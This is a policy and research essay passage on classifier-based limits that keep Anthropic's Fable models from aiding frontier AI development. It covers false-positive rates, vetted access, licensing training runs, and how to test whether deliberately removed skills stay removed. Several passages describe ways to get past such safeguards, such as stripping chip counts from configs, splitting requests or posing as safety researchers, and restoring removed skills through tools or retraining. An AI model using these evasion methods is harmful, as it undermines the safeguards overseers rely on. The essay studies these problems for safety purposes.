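The restriction still applies to Fable 5.2, the newest version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable's safeguards as covering cybersecurity and biology, and the summary of the Anthropic system card for Fable 5.1 gives the same two examples. But Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* also lists frontier model development among the restricted subjects for Fable 5 and 5.1, and its replacement, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, adds 5.2. Both help pages say that the fallback is meant to be visible. The policy of secretly weakening Fable's answers lasted two days.

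The examples on the current page are distributed training infrastructure, AI chip design, and kernels for "certain non-standard chips". The last phrase suggests that Fable will still help with many kernels for common GPUs. That limit would be sensible, since older models already write such kernels fairly well.

In Anthropic's apps, if a classifier flags a request about frontier model development, Opus 5 answers it instead. The app shows a notice, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Developers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal with a category label and can set up an automatic retry on another model. After such a retry, Anthropic's system sends later requests in that conversation to the fallback model for about an hour. In both cases, a mistaken flag can also affect later answers in the conversation.

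The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads. An interpretability researcher might ask a harmless question about a linear probe while the project folder contains the code used to pretrain the model being studied. That code alone could trigger the fallback.

How much a user loses depends on the difference between the two models. On the optimizer version of the NanoGPT speedrun, Opus 5 achieved about two-thirds of Fable 5's improvement, although it ran for a third as long. On Anthropic's test of diagnosing faults in its systems, Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5.1. If that result carries over to other companies' clusters, users who are switched to Opus 5 would lose almost nothing when debugging a large training run, which is one of the skills the restriction covers.

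Testing the model has become harder too. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Fable 5's classifiers interfered with independent evaluations. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded switches to Opus in a separate log, so evaluators had to search for the tasks Opus had answered. Most evaluators connected to the model directly and got refusals instead. If a model can solve 80 percent of the problems in a test but a classifier blocks a random tenth of them, counting refusals as failures lowers its score to 72 percent.

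### Why most flags could be mistakes

A classifier can be right about nearly all requests and still be wrong most of the time when it flags one. As an illustration, suppose it flags 3 requests in 10,000, which matches Anthropic's original estimate, and that only 1 in 10,000 is truly frontier development. That second number is invented. Even if the classifier catches every real case, at least two flags in three are mistaken. In general,

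share of flags that are mistaken = 1 − (share of requests that are real cases × share of those caught) / share of requests flagged

The answer depends heavily on how common real cases are.

| Real cases per 10,000 requests | Mistaken flags if the classifier catches all of them | Mistaken flags if it catches 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90 percent | 92 percent |
| 1 | 67 percent | 73 percent |
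| 2 | 33 percent | 47 percent |
| 3 | 0 percent | 20 percent |

Even with a perfect catch rate, the second row implies that only one harmless request in 5,000 is wrongly flagged. Anthropic may therefore be right that this category had one of its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, even if most flags are wrong. To find out whether most are wrong, people would have to check a sample of flagged requests and publish the share that were correctly flagged.

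The original flag rate of 0.03 percent may also be too low for the current version. When Anthropic made the restriction visible, it warned that users might see more false positives. If the flag rate rose tenfold, an increase Mowshowitz was willing to accept, and real cases stayed at 1 in 10,000, 97 percent of flags would be false positives.

Mistaken flags will fall disproportionately on people who train models, because their harmless requests look most like frontier development. Suppose safety researchers send 5 of every 10,000 requests and receive one of the two mistaken flags. They would lose the best model on a fifth of their requests, while almost nobody else would notice the restriction. An error rate averaged over all traffic would not show this difference.

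Anthropic could raise the score at which a classifier flags a request, but the classifier would then miss more real cases. In June, Anthropic said it had prioritized coverage over precision to launch Fable sooner. Early results were crude in other subjects too. On June 10, Understanding AI's reporter asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got a downgrade, though the same question worked normally soon afterwards.

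### Telling a safety researcher from a competitor

The size of an experiment is the most useful clue. Most of the safety experiments described earlier used small models, adapters or a single GPU, and a classifier can learn to allow requests for work like this. It can also detect signs of a frontier run, such as a configuration file for 10,000 chips.

| Safety researcher's request | What it looks like | What would help to tell it apart |
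|---|---|---|
| Train a small model to cheat on tests | Fine-tuning with public tools | The small scale |
| Write a sparse kernel for a huge autoencoder | Kernel work for a frontier model | The purpose of the code, if the classifier can follow it |
| Find out why a job on 64 chips keeps hanging | Distributed training | Whether the job is part of something larger |
| Run full reinforcement learning on a large model with a planted flaw | A competitor's post-training | Who is asking, and what they will do with the model |

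A competitor can remove many of these clues. Its engineers could delete the number of chips from the configuration file, ask about one function at a time, or say they were doing safety research. Actual safety researchers would probably leave the suspicious details in, so an easily fooled classifier could block honest users more often than determined rivals.

In the last row of the table, the same training system can serve either capabilities or safety research, so even a perfect reading of the code might not show which one it is for. The developer has to find that out some other way.

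### What vetted access would solve

With vetting, a developer decides which people or organizations to help instead of judging each request. Anthropic already does this in other fields. Organizations working on cyberdefense or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2, which has more permissive safeguards than Fable. According to its help page, Anthropic is considering more access for those two fields, but the page lists no program for AI safety researchers.

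Such a program would deal with the last row of the table. Anthropic could ask what a team was studying, whose chips it was using and whether it planned to release the trained model, then exempt the whole project. These exemptions would also remove many mistaken flags. In the illustration above, exempting the safety researchers would cut flags from 3 to 2 per 10,000 requests and raise the share of correct flags from a third to a half.

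Some cases would still be difficult. OpenAI and Google have safety teams, but their engineers could pass anything useful to the capabilities teams at the same company. A university group might develop a cheaper way to train interpretable models, then publish it for everyone. Small groups and people working alone would find it hardest to prove that they qualify, and they have the fewest alternatives if Anthropic turns them down.

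Anthropic also has a conflict of interest, because it would decide which critics, rivals and academic groups get the best tool and could gain commercially from refusing them. An independent body could make these decisions under published rules, with a deadline and a right of appeal. Anthropic would still run the software, but it couldn't quietly treat another company's safety team as a commercial rival.

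### Licensing the training run instead

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed intervening at an earlier stage, by licensing or forbidding large training runs aimed at automating AI research. Unlike Fable's classifiers, this restriction would apply to the leading developer as well as its customers.

Regulating training runs would also avoid the base-rate problem. A classifier has to judge an enormous number of short requests in seconds. Very few companies can afford a frontier training run, so a regulator could spend weeks on each one and ask for the plans, the data and the list of reinforcement learning tasks. A company would find it hard to give another explanation for a run that rewards a model for pretraining other models faster.

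Most training runs wouldn't be that clear. Ready's complaint about frontier development and ordinary products applies here too, since a company that trains a model to program better will also make it a better research engineer. The company could leave out every task that mentions AI research and still train the model on debugging, long experiments and improving a score by trial and error. A rule based on the company's stated aim would be easy to get around, but a rule covering every run likely to improve AI research skills would cover nearly every frontier model.

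The regulator also has to decide which training runs count as large. If algorithms improve efficiency sixfold a year, one of the estimates given earlier, then after two years a run just under a fixed compute limit will produce a model that would have needed 36 times as much compute at the start. Lowering the limit each year would help but would bring more developers under the rule. A company could also train an existing model further on research tasks, using far less compute than the original run. A national license requirement wouldn't bind developers abroad unless other governments adopted similar rules.

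A licensing system can be useful even if its boundaries are unclear. A regulator could presume that any training run above a certain size needs a license and let companies argue for exceptions. But the size of a run would then matter much more than whether it was meant to automate AI research, and the proposal would become a general limit on frontier training.

### When the developer is the one at the frontier

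Jeremy Howard proposed reversing Anthropic's restriction, so that the leading lab would be the one barred from using its best model for frontier work. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," Howard wrote in a post that Fortune (2026) quotes.

Howard's criticism of the restriction is strong, because the restriction does nothing to slow Anthropic itself. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Anthropic's decision that its newest model still hadn't crossed the company's threshold for automated research, citing METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup at Anthropic. Large rivals have strong models of their own and lose little when Claude refuses to help them, so restricting only customers is a poor way to slow the frontier.

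However, Howard's rule wouldn't stop frontier progress. The leading lab would still have its staff, its chips and its older models. Everyone else could use the best model to catch up, and whoever overtook the leader would then have to stop using its own new model. If two equal companies worked twice as fast with the best model as without it, they would take turns in the lead, and each would have the best model's help about half the time. Both would then advance at 1.5 times the unaided pace, rather than 2 times. This slowdown would depend on labs releasing every new model and on someone checking how they used it internally.

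Anthropic has since accepted a small limit of this kind. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This answers Howard's point in principle, because it covers the developer's own use. It also avoids many of the problems with classifiers, since Anthropic knows which teams its staff work on and what their projects are for. If safety teams can use a new model from the first day, they get a two-week head start.

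The effect on speed is probably tiny. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 at intervals of 84 and 69 days, so a 14-day wait would cover a little under a fifth of the average interval. During the wait, capabilities researchers can presumably keep using the previous model. If the old model lets them work at 1.9 times the unaided pace and the new one at 2 times, waiting 14 days delays them by 0.7 days. If the old model's figure is 1.5 times instead, the delay is 3.5 days.

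A longer wait would slow capabilities teams more, but the effect also depends on how good the older model is. If these teams always had to work one generation behind, they would be 5 percent slower in the first example and 25 percent slower in the second. The policy would slow them most after a sudden jump in model ability, when extra time for safety work would be most valuable.

The 14-day wait for Anthropic's capabilities teams also does little to reduce the company's head start over everyone else. Lambert estimated, from the original Mythos rollout, that Fable 5 had finished training more than two months before its release. If so, those teams could wait 14 days and still have the model at least six weeks before the public did.

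## Testing whether the right skills were lost

A developer can weaken a model's engineering skills by changing its training or by restricting what it helps with. Either way, the developer has to find out what the model lost. The basic test compares the weakened model with the original on two sets of tasks.

### Two sets of tasks

One set of tasks covers the targeted skills. For kernels, it might include speeding up operations on common GPUs and on a chip released after the model's training data ends. The other set covers skills that safety researchers need the model to keep, such as fine-tuning a small model, working out why a job on eight chips crashed, and noticing that an experiment doesn't test what it's supposed to. Both models should get the same tools, time and number of attempts. Testers should count refusals separately from failures, because a model that refuses may still have the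 skill.

Selectivity compares the two losses:

selectivity = proportional loss in the targeted skill / proportional loss in the skills to keep

Suppose the kernel score falls from 60 to 30 and the safety score falls from 50 to 45. The losses are 50 percent and 10 percent, so the selectivity is 5. A selectivity of 1 would mean that both scores fell by the same percentage.

Suppose someone fine-tunes the weakened model and its kernel score recovers to 55. The lasting loss is (60 − 55)/60, or about 8 percent. If the safety score stays at 45, the selectivity based on lasting losses is 0.8, so the developer has hurt safety research slightly more than kernel-writing.

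Chance affects the selectivity ratio a lot because the safety loss it divides by is small. If each model makes 3,200 attempts at safety tasks, testers can measure the five-point fall to within about 2.5 points. The safety loss could then be anywhere from 5 to 15 percent, and the selectivity ratio anywhere from 3.3 to 10. With 200 attempts per model, the margin is about 10 points, which is too wide to tell whether the safety score fell at all.

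The size of the measured loss also depends on the scale. On Anthropic's task of speeding up a small training run, Mythos 5 averaged a speedup of 70 and Opus 4.7 averaged 51, which is 27 percent lower. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally, Opus 4.7's result is only 7 percent lower. A developer could pick whichever scale makes its method look better, so it should commit to one before testing.

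### When both sets measure general ability

A model that gets worse at everything usually loses more on hard tasks than on easy ones. For example, an earlier version of the same model, saved before training finished, might score 40 on kernels and 45 on safety tasks. Compared with the finished model, it would have a selectivity of 3.3, although nobody targeted any skill. Testers should therefore compare the shaped model with an ordinary model of about the same overall ability. In this example, shaping accounts for only 10 of the 30 points lost on kernels.

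The safety tasks can also be too general. If they mostly consist of questions about papers, a model could keep its score while losing the debugging skill that safety researchers use every day.

Safety benchmarks have had a similar problem for years. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined 26 chat models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks into one measure of general ability, which captured 71 percent of the variation between the models. They then correlated each safety benchmark's ranking of the models with their ranking by general ability. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

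| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising stronger models | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text adventures | −0.50 |
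| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The ordinary benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so the first four safety benchmarks were at least as closely tied to general ability as a typical ability test. Ren and colleagues warned that a company could train a bigger model and advertise its higher scores as safety progress.

The scoring rule alone can change the result. When Ren and colleagues measured only the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, the correlation with accuracy was 0.20. It was 0.96 when they used the Brier score, the squared penalty suggested earlier for training models to predict experiments. The Brier score works for improving a single model's forecasts, but as a test of judgement across several models it would mostly measure accuracy.

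Newer studies still find a strong general factor. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks and found that a single component explained 79 percent of the variation in scores, partly because newer models are better at almost everything. Three factors predicted a held-out benchmark slightly better than one did, but with some prediction methods one factor did better. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the leading component's share fell from 92 percent to 64 percent when reasoning models arrived. That drop would suggest that skills are becoming easier to separate, but the 64 percent figure comes from only four models.

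These correlations don't show whether shaping can work. Tall people tend to weigh more, but a person can lose weight without getting shorter. Similarly, two skills can rise together from one model to the next, and a developer might still be able to change one without changing the other. The correlations are a reason to distrust a set of tasks until testers have tried it on an ordinary weaker model.

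### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

Suppose 80 percent of the safety tasks are so easy that both models always solve them, and the success rate on the remaining hard tasks falls from 50 to 25 percent. The overall score drops only from 90 to 85, a loss of less than 6 percent, even though the model lost half its ability on the tasks that could show a difference. If the kernel score also halved, the reported selectivity would be 9 instead of the true figure of 1.

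Very hard tasks also hide losses. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. If testers recorded only whether a model met that standard, all six would score zero, and the test could not detect any skills lost to shaping. Partial credit and a mix of tasks that the original model solves between about 20 and 80 percent of the time both help.

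### Getting the skill back

A model's scores when it works alone are weak evidence of what a determined user could do with it. Testers should repeat the kernel tasks with manuals, a compiler and a timing program available, because the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well once they could read the missing information. Testers should also allow many attempts and keep the fastest correct kernel.

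A team should then try to restore the skill through further training, with a fixed budget of money and computing. Defenses trained against one kind of attack often fail against slightly different ones, so this team shouldn't be the one that removed the skill, and the developer shouldn't choose its methods. Siddiqui and colleagues note that unlearned abilities can also return by accident, so testers should check the model after ordinary fine-tuning for an unrelated job too.

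Finally, testers should let users combine the shaped model with the best public alternative. The next table continues the earlier example with invented scores, on the assumption that the safety score stays at 45.

| Condition | Kernel score | Loss from 60 | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped model alone | 30 | 50 percent | 5 |
| With manuals, tools and many attempts | 42 | 30 percent | 3 |
| With another public model for kernels | 52 | 13 percent | 1.3 |
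| After an attempt to restore the skill | 55 | 8 percent | 0.8 |

In practice, the safety score would probably change too, so testers need to run both sets of tasks in every condition. The most relevant row depends on the user. A customer who can't retrain the model may still have manuals and a rival's model, while a company with the model's parameters can use everything in the table.

### Why scores don't show how fast research goes

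Even a trustworthy selectivity score doesn't measure how much of a team's work needs the lost skill (f in the speedup formula) or how people adapt. For example, a researcher whose model writes poor kernels might ask a colleague, use an existing library or choose a different experiment.

On June 12, 2026, a US export-control order shut off Claude Fable 5, and developers who used it in Claude Code had to return to older models, mostly Opus 4.8, until July 1. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026) describes how Yining Hua of Harvard used the shutdown as a natural experiment. The rate at which developers got code merged barely changed. Starting to use a coding agent at all had made far more difference than which model it ran on.

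This is weak evidence about research. The shutdown lasted under three weeks, and merge counts don't show how difficult or valuable the code was. The result is compatible with the 1.8-fold speedup from Fable 5 in METR's fine-tuning pilot, because that pilot used a task with a clear score and compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, which is weaker than Opus 4.8. Taking away a better model may slow optimization tasks a lot but ordinary software work very little.

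### What happened when METR ran trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure the effect of AI on real work. The trial had 16 developers list 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20 percent.

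METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In its February 2026 update, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18 percent for developers from the first trial and by 4 percent for new ones. The 95 percent intervals for the change in time were −38 to +9 percent and −15 to +9 percent, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

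METR doesn't trust these estimates much, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made things worse. When developers worked on something else while an agent ran, they also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

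To see how much this kind of selection can matter, suppose AI cuts the time needed for half of a developer's tasks by 10 percent and for the other half by 70 percent. If all tasks are equally long, the average saving is 40 percent. But if the developer keeps half of the tasks with the larger saving out of the trial, the trial finds an average saving of 30 percent. METR likewise thinks its estimates probably understate the true speedup.

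A trial of a shaped model would avoid the worst of this problem because everyone would have a capable AI assistant, and nobody would have to go back to working by hand. Participants might still hold back kernel tasks if they guessed they had the weaker model, so assigning tasks would be better than letting people choose them.

### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys are far cheaper than trials. In a survey METR published in May 2026, 349 technical workers estimated how much AI increased the value of their work. The median estimates ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question, while the median estimate for speed alone was 3 times. Like Greenblatt, METR thinks speed figures overstate the benefit.

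Even the lower figures are doubtful. The median respondent thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, about when the first trial measured a slowdown, though in different people. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident both had exaggerated. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

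A developer might be tempted to use a survey to show that its shaped model is safe. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic similarly relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research, because models had reached the top of the scale on most of the company's tests of autonomous work.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found serious problems with this evidence. The key survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 40 percent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero. Staff could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to help rule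 out a dangerous level of ability.

Anthropic asked the five people who originally gave higher answers to clarify what they meant, but did not ask the people whose answers were reassuring. It then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests and months of public use without any sign of such automation.

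Staff at a company that had just spent months on shaping would be under similar pressure to report that safety research hadn't suffered. Surveys can still help explain a result, for example by showing which tasks people stopped giving to the shaped model.

### The missing trial

Nobody appears to have published a trial that measures how a shaped model affects safety and capabilities researchers. One could recruit equal numbers of each and assign every person eight tasks, four with the original model and four with the shaped one, in random order. Both models would have the same name and interface. Participants, unlike Fable 5's customers in June, would agree in advance to use a weaker model some of the time.

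The tasks should match the work each group does. Before the trial, researchers in similar teams would record how they spend their working time over a few weeks. If a capabilities team spends 10 percent of its time on kernels, about 10 percent of its tasks should involve kernels. Otherwise the organizers could produce almost any result by choosing the mix of tasks. A capabilities task might be to make a training run reach a given loss sooner, or to get a model running on an unfamiliar chip. A safety task might be to find a planted flaw or to work out what a probe is detecting.

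The main outcome would be the time each person takes to reach a standard set beforehand, with a limit of eight hours. Experts who don't know which model a person used would grade the work. Abandoned or unfinished tasks have to count as taking longer than eight hours, because excluding them would hide the worst effects of the weaker model. The organizers should also record GPU use, since people may make up for bad code by running more experiments.

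The number of tasks needed depends on the difference between the two groups' losses. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level,

total tasks = (11.2 × s / d)²

Here s is the spread of completion times on a logarithmic scale, and d is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the safety group's remaining speed to the capabilities group's. The width of the interval in METR's first trial implies that s is about 0.6. If the shaped model reduces capabilities researchers' speed by 32 percent and safety researchers' speed by 8 percent, d is ln(0.92/0.68), or 0.30.

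At $150 an hour, a participant costs $1,200 per eight-hour task. Eight GPUs at $3 an hour each add $192, an agent at $22 an hour adds $176, and an hour of expert grading adds $150, for a total of roughly $1,700.

| Speed lost by capabilities and safety researchers | Tasks | People | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 and 8 percent | 490 | 62 | $0.8 million |
| 20 and 5 percent | 1,530 | 191 | $2.6 million |
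| 8 and 0.8 percent | 7,950 | 994 | $13.7 million |

The last row uses the earlier guesses for removing all kernel-writing skill. That trial would need about 500 qualified safety researchers, so it may be impossible to run. The trial in the first row would need only 31, about as many as the 28 who took part in Anthropic's August experiment, so it makes sense to start with a model that has lost several engineering skills at once. These costs exclude making the shaped model.

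Showing that the loss of skills did not slow safety research takes more data than showing that it slowed capabilities research more. In the smallest trial, safety researchers would do 245 tasks, and the 95 percent interval for their slowdown would extend about 15 percent in either direction. Even if the trial found no slowdown, they could have lost 14 percent of their speed. Narrowing the interval to 5 percent either way would take about 2,200 safety tasks and $3.8 million.

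Assigned tasks can't show whether a team chooses worse questions or publishes less, so a second trial would have to follow real projects. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) shows how hard that is. Anthropic gave Claude Code to 400 randomly chosen social scientists for two months. Within six months, they had started 14 percent more empirical projects than a control group but hadn't submitted or posted more papers. Access also changed behavior less than one might expect, with 42 percent of the group with Claude Code using AI for data analysis, compared with 35 percent of the control group.

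A six-month trial of a shaped model should count completed experiments and have experts rate the results, instead of waiting for papers. It should also randomize whole teams, because colleagues share code. If participants can use other companies' models, the trial will measure the real-world effect of shaping, but that effect may be too small to detect.

### Results for and against shaping

Before they see any data, the organizers should say what result would convince them. It would be reasonable to count the result in favor of shaping if capabilities researchers lose at least three times as much speed as safety researchers, and the interval for the safety group excludes a loss of more than 5 percent. Both findings should hold when participants have manuals and other public models, and after a well-funded attempt to restore the skill.

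Similar losses in both groups would count against shaping. A large loss for capabilities researchers would also count against it if the loss disappears once they can use a rival's model, especially if safety researchers still lose speed because they can't afford the alternatives. The same is true if safety researchers finish just as quickly but experts find more mistakes in their work, since a safety team may not notice those mistakes for months.

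The kernel score could also halve without either group slowing down. The developer would then have removed the skill it targeted, but capabilities research wouldn't have depended on that skill enough for the loss to matter.
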